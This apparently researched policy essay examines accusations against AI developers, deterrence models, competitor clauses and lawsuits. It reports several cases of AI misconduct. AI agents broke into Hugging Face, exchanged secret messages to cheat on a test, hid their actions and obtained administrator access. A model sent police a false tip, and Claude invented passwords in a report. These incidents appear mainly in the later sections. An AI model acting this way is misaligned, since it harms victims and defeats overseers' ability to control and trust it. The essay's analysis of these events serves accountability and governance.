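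A researcher who blogs as djnn and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for listing no "indicators of compromise", such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints the attackers used. Reports on hacking groups usually include these so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Beaumont added that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf tools involved. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else could.

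Others questioned the motive behind the accusation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an alarmed US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated companies instead of the public, were manipulating him. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open-weight models that strict rules might have restricted. Chinese officials said that their country opposed hacking, and they objected to accusations made without evidence.

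The report's claims are easier to assess separately, because Anthropic's interest differed from one to the next. Anthropic could see in its own logs that hackers had misused Claude, and the misuse was embarrassing to report, so there is little reason to doubt that claim. The company also made the embarrassing admission that Claude had exaggerated its findings, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

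Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the attack made Claude look capable and supported the company's advice that defenders should adopt AI themselves. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate without the logs. Anthropic also first said the attack involved thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. It deserves credit for the prompt correction, but the mistake had made the attack sound more dramatic.

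The attribution to China had the least public evidence behind it. Anthropic said it had notified the victims and the authorities, but it named no victim, and none came forward in the weeks after the report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding names, such as protecting victims or an investigation, but a reader can't give much weight to evidence that only the accuser has seen. Accusations of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, often have the same weakness. An embedded evaluator could help by reading the logs and publishing a judgement without exposing the victims.

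In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. This makes it more plausible that AI could have done most of the work in the 2025 intrusion, but it does not confirm the percentage and is not evidence of who the attackers were.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

A year later, on 18 November 2026, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence accusation against Anthropic. The signatories say the company warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They say it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

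Anthropic's own statements support much of the accusation about self-improvement. In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, according to Mint. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* quotes Anthropic as warning that full self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", and as claiming that its faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". Whether Anthropic "races" is a matter of interpretation. Any developer that uses AI to write code gains speed, even if it has no plan to remove people from the process.

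The charge about pledges is the easiest to check. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if competitors went ahead. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) recounts. Under the new policy, the company will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that the revision was not a U-turn.

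It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but not that it did so quietly, since it published the new policy and its reasons, and Kaplan defended it in a national magazine. The company also took on new duties, including publishing risk reports every three to six months and matching or exceeding competitors' safety efforts. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes the revision in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* as Anthropic dropping its "veneer of safety". She thought the old policy had been inadequate from the start because it focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms.

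The evidence on Anthropic's lobbying is mixed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit that organised the statement, says that Anthropic resisted several bills, including California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Exame found that Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic publicly backed SB 53, a transparency bill that California passed.

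In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly, in exchange for a strong national standard. He promised to make it clearer that states could still regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the reply at length and answers that the draft was not a strong standard.

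It is harder to say whether any of this was "self-serving", because the same law can serve a company and the public. CAIS makes a more testable version of the charge, that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would constrain it. Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This seems to favour the company, but it is still consistent with CAIS's charge, because Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and such a rule would burden it less than other developers.

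A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules stricter than its own practice. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days. The proposal is only weak evidence against CAIS's charge, because it requires nothing of Anthropic until it becomes law, and in the same document Amodei asked for tighter export controls that would hold back Chinese competitors.

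### Anthropic's reply, and the people who signed

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that two months earlier the company had answered similar criticism from a departing researcher by saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Amodei's November proposals bear on the charge of racing, though he did not present them as a reply. He said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. If the company's account is right, the delay was a real sacrifice.

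At least 80 people had signed the three-sentence statement by the first day, and CAIS counted more than 1,000 by late November. They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. But few of the signatories could know more about Anthropic than its public documents show. The signatures are therefore evidence that many people find the public case persuasive, not that each of them had separate evidence for it.

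Some signatories had commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and left in August 2025. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and leads a movement for building AI as fast as possible, runs an AI hardware company. Dellinger (2026) notes in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Verdon worries Anthropic will lock other companies into safety requirements. Advocates of a halt to frontier AI signed the same text because they think Anthropic is moving too fast. Such different people could agree partly because the text is vague and does not define or name a safe AI company.

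According to the website, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but the statement singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Holly Elmore, a signatory who runs PauseAI US, makes the same argument in *Anthropic delenda est*, where she calls Anthropic "the most insidious" AI company, if not the most evil. It is reasonable to judge this charge of hypocrisy by Anthropic's own promises, but the charge gives an investor no reason to think that Claude is more dangerous than Grok.

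Nate Soares, another signatory, made a more precise case the next day under the name So8res. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he wrote that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei replied that the concerns of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Anyone can watch the interview and read Coxon's post, so a false accusation would be easy to expose.

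Hendrycks said that "numerous" AI safety groups agreed with the statement in private but feared that signing it would lose them relationships or funding. If he is right, the absence of their names means little, and the safety researchers who did sign deserve more credit. But nobody can check whether those groups agreed in private. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open-weight models, gave a different reason for not signing. He thinks Anthropic is "power seeking" but found the statement too strong.

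### The organiser and the timing

Hendrycks directs CAIS, and xAI appointed him safety adviser in 2023. He took a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site. He still held the role in July 2025, when he defended xAI against Marks. The November 2026 list of signatories gives only his position at CAIS, so it is unclear from the list whether he still advises xAI. The title also borrows an insult that Elon Musk had used for months. The Federal's *Elon Musk says Anthropic’s Claude AI is ‘misanthropic and evil’, 'hates men'* reports that when Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round, Musk replied that the company was doomed to end up "Misanthropic".

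Financial interests suggest that xAI was not behind the statement. Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX, xAI's owner, is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). SpaceX would lose a lot of money if Anthropic failed. Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) also reports that Hendrycks wants developers to pause frontier training, which gives him a simpler motive for the statement.

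CAIS could have been clearer about its role. Its announcement that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said that CAIS had "joined" the coalition. Its newsletter later said that CAIS had led the statement, and the website had listed CAIS contact addresses from the start.

CAIS published the statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, after an offering that raised more than $81 billion. A warning is most useful to investors before they buy, but one day gave them little time to check it and Anthropic little time to respond. The statement contained no specific request to investors. Most of its evidence had been public for weeks or months, so CAIS could have published earlier. It probably chose the date to get attention, as campaigns normally do, and that has no bearing on whether the February policy was weaker than the old one.

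### Why an interested accuser can still be right

The rival's motive affects only one number in the calculation, the 0.6 chance that it would make the accusation even if the accusation were false. If the rival is so hostile that this chance rises to 0.9, the accusation is no longer evidence, and the reader's belief stays at 30%. The belief would fall only if the reader thought the rival more likely to make the accusation when it is false than when it is true, which is rarely plausible. Boaz Barak's complaint that Grok 4 had no system card was correct, although he worked for a competitor when he made it.

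An accuser's motive affects how much checking an accusation needs. When a reader has only a rival's word, the charge is more likely false than true, but a reader who dismisses it will be wrong 39% of the time. If the reader also has the document, the charge is probably true, and believing it will be wrong only 13% of the time. Checking is therefore most valuable when the accuser stands to gain and has offered no evidence.

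Once a reader has checked an accusation, the accuser's motive matters mainly because it may have led them to leave facts out. The signatories mention that Anthropic weakened its pledges but not that it promised risk reports at the same time, and they mention self-serving lobbying but not Anthropic's support for SB 53. Anthropic's espionage report gave the number of targets but not the technical details that would have let others check the story. Anyone checking an interested party's claims should also look for what that party left out.

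## Does the risk of exposure make developers act more safely?

False accusations mislead readers and affect how developers behave. A developer deciding whether to skip a safeguard weighs what it would save against what it would lose if someone found out, but it also has to consider whether critics would attack it even if it kept the safeguard.

Let *s* be what the developer saves by skipping the safeguard, and *L* what it loses when people believe an accusation against it. Suppose that someone exposes an unsafe developer with probability *p*, and that someone wrongly accuses a safe developer with probability *q*. (These letters have nothing to do with the *p* and *q* of the earlier algebra.) On average, the unsafe developer ends up with *s* − *pL* and the safe one with −*qL*. Safety pays only if

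(*p* − *q*)*L* > *s*.

Suppose the safeguard costs 10, an accusation causes a loss of 40, and an unsafe developer has a 0.5 chance of exposure. A developer that skips the safeguard then loses 20 on average. If *q*, the chance that a safe developer is accused anyway, is 0.1, a developer that uses the safeguard loses 14 on average (10 for the safeguard and 4 from accusations), so it does better by using it. If *q* is 0.3, that loss rises to 22, and the developer does better by skipping the safeguard. The two losses are equal when *q* is 0.25.

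False accusations weaken deterrence because a developer can avoid only the damage that depends on its own conduct. A rival that would make an accusation with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true deters nothing, however much harm it can do. Heavier losses can make up for some false accusations, but the loss required rises quickly as false accusations become more likely. If an unsafe developer is accused with probability *p* = 0.5, the loss *L* must exceed 50 when a safe developer is accused with probability *q* = 0.3, and 200 when *q* = 0.45.

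Specific charges deter better than vague ones because a developer can act to avoid them. It can avoid the charge that it published no system card by publishing one, but it can do little to stop a competitor from calling it "reckless".

### When critics have to investigate

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) presents a model in which *p* and *q* depend on the quality of journalism. Companies choose to make a safe or an unsafe AI product, and users choose whether to adopt it. Users lose more from an unsafe product than they gain from a safe one. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news outlet that is right half the time, or pay for a better outlet that judges companies correctly with probability *a*. Over time, companies and users copy the strategies that have worked best, an approach called evolutionary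 game theory.

Suppose that every user follows the better outlet. A safe company then makes a sale with probability *a* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *a*. If a sale is worth *b* and safety costs *c*, it follows from the model's payoffs that safety pays when

(2*a* − 1)*b* > *c*.

This is the deterrence condition again, with *a* as the chance of exposure and 1 − *a* as the chance of a false accusation. If the outlet is right 75% of the time, safety is profitable only when a sale is worth more than twice the cost of safety, and if the outlet is right 50% of the time, safety is never profitable.

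In the simulations, safe products and willing users could spread together unless the outlet was too unreliable, its reports cost too much, or safety cost too much. The payoffs also imply that this outcome is hard to sustain. Once almost every company is safe, users do better by adopting every product without paying for reports, so an unsafe company can make sales again.

The outlets in this model never decide how hard to work. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, had given commentators that choice in an earlier model, which also included regulators. A commentator can pay to investigate a developer, in which case it always reaches the right answer, or it can guess. A correct report improves its reputation and an incorrect one damages it. If all users follow the reports, investigating pays when

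*w*(*gain* + *loss*) > *cost*,

where *w* is the probability that a guess is wrong, *gain* is the reputation a commentator earns by being right, and *loss* is what it forfeits by being wrong. In the harder of the cases that the researchers studied, an investigation cost 5 and guesses were wrong half the time, so the gain and loss had to total more than 10.

Developers chose safety when every commentator investigated, even though regulators made no effort. When commentators had little reputation at stake, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles. The models playing commentators investigated when the reward for being right was high enough, much as the theory predicted.

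The cost of investigating AI developers is a serious obstacle for their critics. Without Anthropic's logs, nobody outside the company could check its account of the 2025 espionage campaign, no matter how much they spent. Giving evaluators access to a developer's records lowers the cost of investigating, which is why Balabanova and colleagues recommended more openness from developers and regulators.

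Both media models leave out the accuser's commercial interest. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, commentators gain only by being right, but a rival developer can win customers with a false accusation that people believe. The companies in both models also don't compete for the same users, so none falls behind by spending time on safety.

### Sanctions between competitors

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models that competition as a race between two developers for a large prize over many rounds. A developer that takes precautions pays for them and moves at normal speed. One that skips them moves faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has won.

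Whether developers act safely depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose an unsafe developer moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one. If the probability of disaster is above about 78%, developers learn to be safe without any outside pressure. If it is below about 33%, they do better on average by taking the risk. Between those figures, they would all be better off if everyone took precautions, but they tend to stop taking them because a careless developer reaches the prize before a careful one.

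The researchers then added developers that punish competitors for ignoring precautions. A punisher slows the competitor down in the next round but also loses some of its own speed. The researchers' examples of punishment are reporting misconduct to the authorities and the media, and refusing to collaborate. In the middle range of risk, punishment reduced unsafe behaviour even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. In the low range, powerful punishment that barely slowed the punisher also discouraged risks that were worth taking. The researchers therefore thought that rewarding careful developers, for example with shared knowledge or staff, was the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is.

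Han and colleagues' result depends on punishers always acting safely and never punishing the wrong developer, which means *q* is zero in the deterrence condition. They acknowledge that a developer might slow a competitor down for bad reasons, but they do not model this, and they leave reputation to later work. They also count only developers' gains and losses, so a risk that looks worth taking in the model might not look that way to members of the public who would suffer in a disaster.

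Another assumption in the model is that punishment slows the target. Critics can't rely on their criticism to do that. xAI, for example, kept releasing models after the criticism of Grok 4.

### How information can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reports a less encouraging result about what competitors know of each other. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

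The teams may also hate losing more than ordinary competitors do. This enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race between two teams.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
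| High enmity, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters little (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability. When both teams can see that the race is close, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. When the teams are less hostile to each other, though, it can be safer for both to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own. A team that doesn't much mind losing won't risk a disaster to catch up, so a leader that can see it has even a modest lead can be careful.

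The teams in this model learn about each other's capability but not their precautions, and nobody punishes carelessness, so they have no reason to hide a missing safeguard. But an accusation about safety often reveals the accused developer's capability too. When Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3, it warned people about an open-weight model and also told every other developer that a Chinese competitor had almost caught up with Anthropic's Mythos model at hacking.

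### Competitor clauses

Exposing a careless developer can also give others an excuse to copy it. Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals operate without them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. At least six referred to the idea, some only implicitly. The table compares three of the clauses, as they stood in 2025.

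| Framework | When the developer may relax its safeguards | Conditions in the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a system with "High or Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously; judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise; announce the change; stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it |
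| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own; invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | None stated |

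OpenAI set itself the strictest conditions. Anthropic did not promise to stay above its competitor's level. Google DeepMind's clause on recommended security levels was the vaguest, although the company had just deleted a broader sentence that made its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on what others did.

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, the clause allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The company widened it in October 2024. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's original frameworks had no such clause.

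Under the February 2026 revision, Anthropic will delay dangerous models only while it believes it has "a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic could therefore stop waiting because a competitor is close, even if that competitor is careful. Close competition also makes the leader cut safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The argument for competitor clauses is that a safeguard does little good if a dangerous person can use another company's model. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that its addition to the risk would then be "small". Williams and colleagues accept that this seems reasonable at first but argue that it holds only under conditions developers can rarely confirm.

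If one developer has already released a model that would help a terrorist with a biological weapon, a second developer's release adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. A terrorist may know only the more famous model, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

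The argument is weaker still for accidents. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second company that drops its safeguards puts its own users at risk too. The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two such models and about 5% with five, even if the models don't help each other.

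A developer also has to establish that the other model is as capable as the developer thinks and that its safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to judge even their own models, and that outsiders can't see some protections. A public accusation appears to supply the missing evidence, but if it is false, another developer may lower its safeguards to match a weakness that doesn't exist.

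Once several developers have lowered their safeguards, the deterrence condition becomes harder to meet. Customers who object to one company's conduct have fewer careful companies to switch to, so each careless company loses less when someone exposes it. Williams and colleagues say the result could be a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone, or a slower version in which each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody tracks the total.

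They report no case of a developer using its clause, so this danger is inferred from what the frameworks permit and from commercial pressure. OpenAI's promise to announce any change would help, because critics could then blame the company for following a bad example. A company that weakens a safeguard after recognising the danger may also find it harder to defend itself in court, since it can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

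### Evidence from workplace safety

Nobody has measured whether exposing one AI developer makes the others safer, but an economist has measured something similar in American workplaces. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces for hazards and fines employers that break its rules. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts managed to inspect fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces that had to comply.

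In 2009 OSHA adopted a common rule for publicising serious violations. When the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA would normally send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. The releases were blunt. An earlier one, about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, suggested that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers and listed missing guardrails and improper wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

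*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had little opportunity to keep their fines below it. Johnson could therefore compare what happened near workplaces on either side of the cutoff and attribute the difference to the publicity.

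Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same industry, whose employers were the most likely to have seen the news. Within 5 kilometres, a press release reduced violations by 73%, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where he worked. The effect was smaller further away but persisted up to 50 kilometres. Injuries fell too, which suggests that employers had made workplaces safer and not just improved their paperwork. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

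The deterrence condition helps explain such a large effect. OSHA published violations after an inspector had visited, found them and set a fine, so a safe employer had little reason to fear a false accusation. The agency also had no competing business to promote. And the savings from breaking the rules were often modest, since a company could install guardrails and fix wiring without falling behind its competitors.

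OSHA could also rely on hundreds of detailed safety standards. An employer that read about the poultry plant could check its own guardrails against them right away. It could not justify removing those guardrails by telling an inspector that a neighboring factory had none. AI developers have no comparable rulebook for how much testing is enough or how isolated a test environment must be. Even where the law requires a safety framework, developers write it themselves. A developer that reads about a competitor's disgrace may therefore not know what to change, or may change only what outsiders can see.

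The figure of 210 inspections also depends on how many workplaces a press release could influence. Johnson (2022), in slides on the study, put the average improvement within 50 kilometres at 75% of what OSHA would have achieved by inspecting every workplace there. If exposing one AI developer improved four competitors at the same rate, it would have about the same effect as three inspections. That effect might still be valuable, because one model can reach millions of people. But with so few companies, a single competitor that ignored the publicity would greatly affect the total risk.

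Pressure from workers may be the part of Johnson's explanation that applies best to AI. In a draft of the study, Johnson (2017) found substantial improvements where unions were strong and none where they were relatively weak. He concluded that employers acted to avoid trouble with their workers, who might demand safer conditions or higher pay after reading about a nearby violation. The effect was also larger in places with strong local newspapers. When the American Economic Association asked him about the decline of local news, Johnson said that workers at companies such as Google now publicise bad practices on social media, and that researchers should study the effects of this.

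AI researchers seldom belong to strong unions, but competitors want to hire them, so a developer has reason to worry about losing them. Unlike injured factory workers, they may not be the people in most danger, and those who own shares in the company may prefer to believe it when it denies an accusation. But researchers can often check the accusation against what they see at work. A false accusation should therefore do a safe developer less damage among its staff than among its customers, while a true one may do an unsafe developer more damage among its staff.

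## Does disclosure change regulation?

OSHA publicised violations of rules that already existed. With AI, the public may learn of a dangerous practice before any law forbids it.

A disclosure can change regulation by prompting officials to look for a response to a problem, by supplying evidence for a particular rule, or by triggering enforcement of an existing law. Almost any alarming story, even a false one, can prompt officials to look for a response. Evidence for a rule has to show that the rule would help, and enforcement needs proof that will hold up in court.

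Disclosures also tend to get credit for whatever officials do next. Those officials may already have been drafting the same bill or preparing the same lawsuit, so a disclosure's effect depends on what they would have done without it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

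Hugging Face, the victim, went public first, on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published their findings. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that an independent review found several hundred agents had exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

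Hugging Face knew someone had broken in, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret. Its disclosures mattered more for incidents the victims might never have noticed. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

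OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, but the news did not break until 23 September. One incident involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Either OpenAI's monitoring failed and it found the access only when it reviewed its agents' past activity, or it knew earlier and withheld a warning. In both cases, Australian officials lost time they could have used to check what the agents had seen.

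### A law that did not apply

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) states that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law, so OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the attack. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. The committee analysed it again in September, after legislators had narrowed it to satisfy opponents. The table compares the incidents that developers would have had to report under each version.

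| Type of incident | July 2025 draft | September 2025 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Always | If it results in death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it | Same exception, and the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe |
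| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, so the narrower text did not cover it. Under the July draft, the damage to Hugging Face might have counted as property damage, and the agents' attempts to hide their actions as deception. Neither version would have exposed the attack sooner, because the 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI learned of this one from the victim.

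On 21 August OpenAI, which had fought SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Here the disclosure clearly changed the agenda, since OpenAI was unlikely to ask for a stronger law without the attack.

A duty to monitor would address the delay in discovering attacks, but OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident. It would include only conduct that could both bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That probably covers the attack on Hugging Face but not an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, which the model could send without bypassing any security. The definition also excludes attacks on a developer's own systems, and California alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained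 administrator-level access to some of the company's systems.

Governor Gavin Newsom's advisers went much further in recommendations he published on 18 November, following a review he had ordered in September. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises them. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more incidents and keep a verified way of shutting their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap the use of AI to build better AI.

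Several of these ideas were older than the attack. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. Legislators added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, to begin in 2030, but removed them before September. Newsom's September order also told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws about independent verifiers and auditors, both introduced in 2025. The incidents probably brought a second review forward and made its proposals tougher, but California would have kept debating audits anyway. The recommendations are not yet law.

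The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation of AI for fear of falling behind China, but Congress has heard evidence. METR testified that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

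OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, sooner than any legislature could have forced it to. Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* links OpenAI's decision to the cyber abilities of its next model as well as to the recent incidents, so the attack on Hugging Face was only part of the reason.

### From disclosure to lawsuit

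Although SB 53 did not apply, older, more general laws did. At the end of September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. LASST does not claim to be a victim, but it wants a court to order OpenAI to keep its technology out of other people's systems. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia had agreed to buy the company. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

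On 12 November, four other nonprofits, whose lawyers included Whitmer, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Much of the evidence in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* comes from the companies' own statements. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a filing from that week in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

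According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

Executives had been issuing such warnings for years, so the nonprofits could have brought a similar case without the attack. But a warning about the future is weak evidence that a company is already breaking the law. After the agents escaped, the nonprofits could cite harms that had already occurred, including the access to Australian health data and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

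California's lawsuit, filed four days later, depends much more on the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of carelessness, misleading the public and obstructing that investigation. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

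OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He also complained that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other developers disclosed breakouts that summer, which supports his point. But no other developer is known to have lost control of several hundred agents at once, and the state could still sue the others.

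The fines could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named as defendants would together owe $400,000. Lawyers can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers who read a misleading statement. Even so, OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's requests for the profits from the alleged misconduct and for a court order to change how it tests its models.

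OpenAI would have faced state lawsuits even without the attack. Florida had sued in June, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and other users and that OpenAI had hidden the risks. In October eight more states sued over similar harms. California Attorney General Bonta had obtained safety concessions from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His office was also already hiring AI experts, as The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* describes.

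The attack probably changed what the states asked for. Florida's original complaint was about the harm ChatGPT did to its users, but in September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The judge has not ruled yet.

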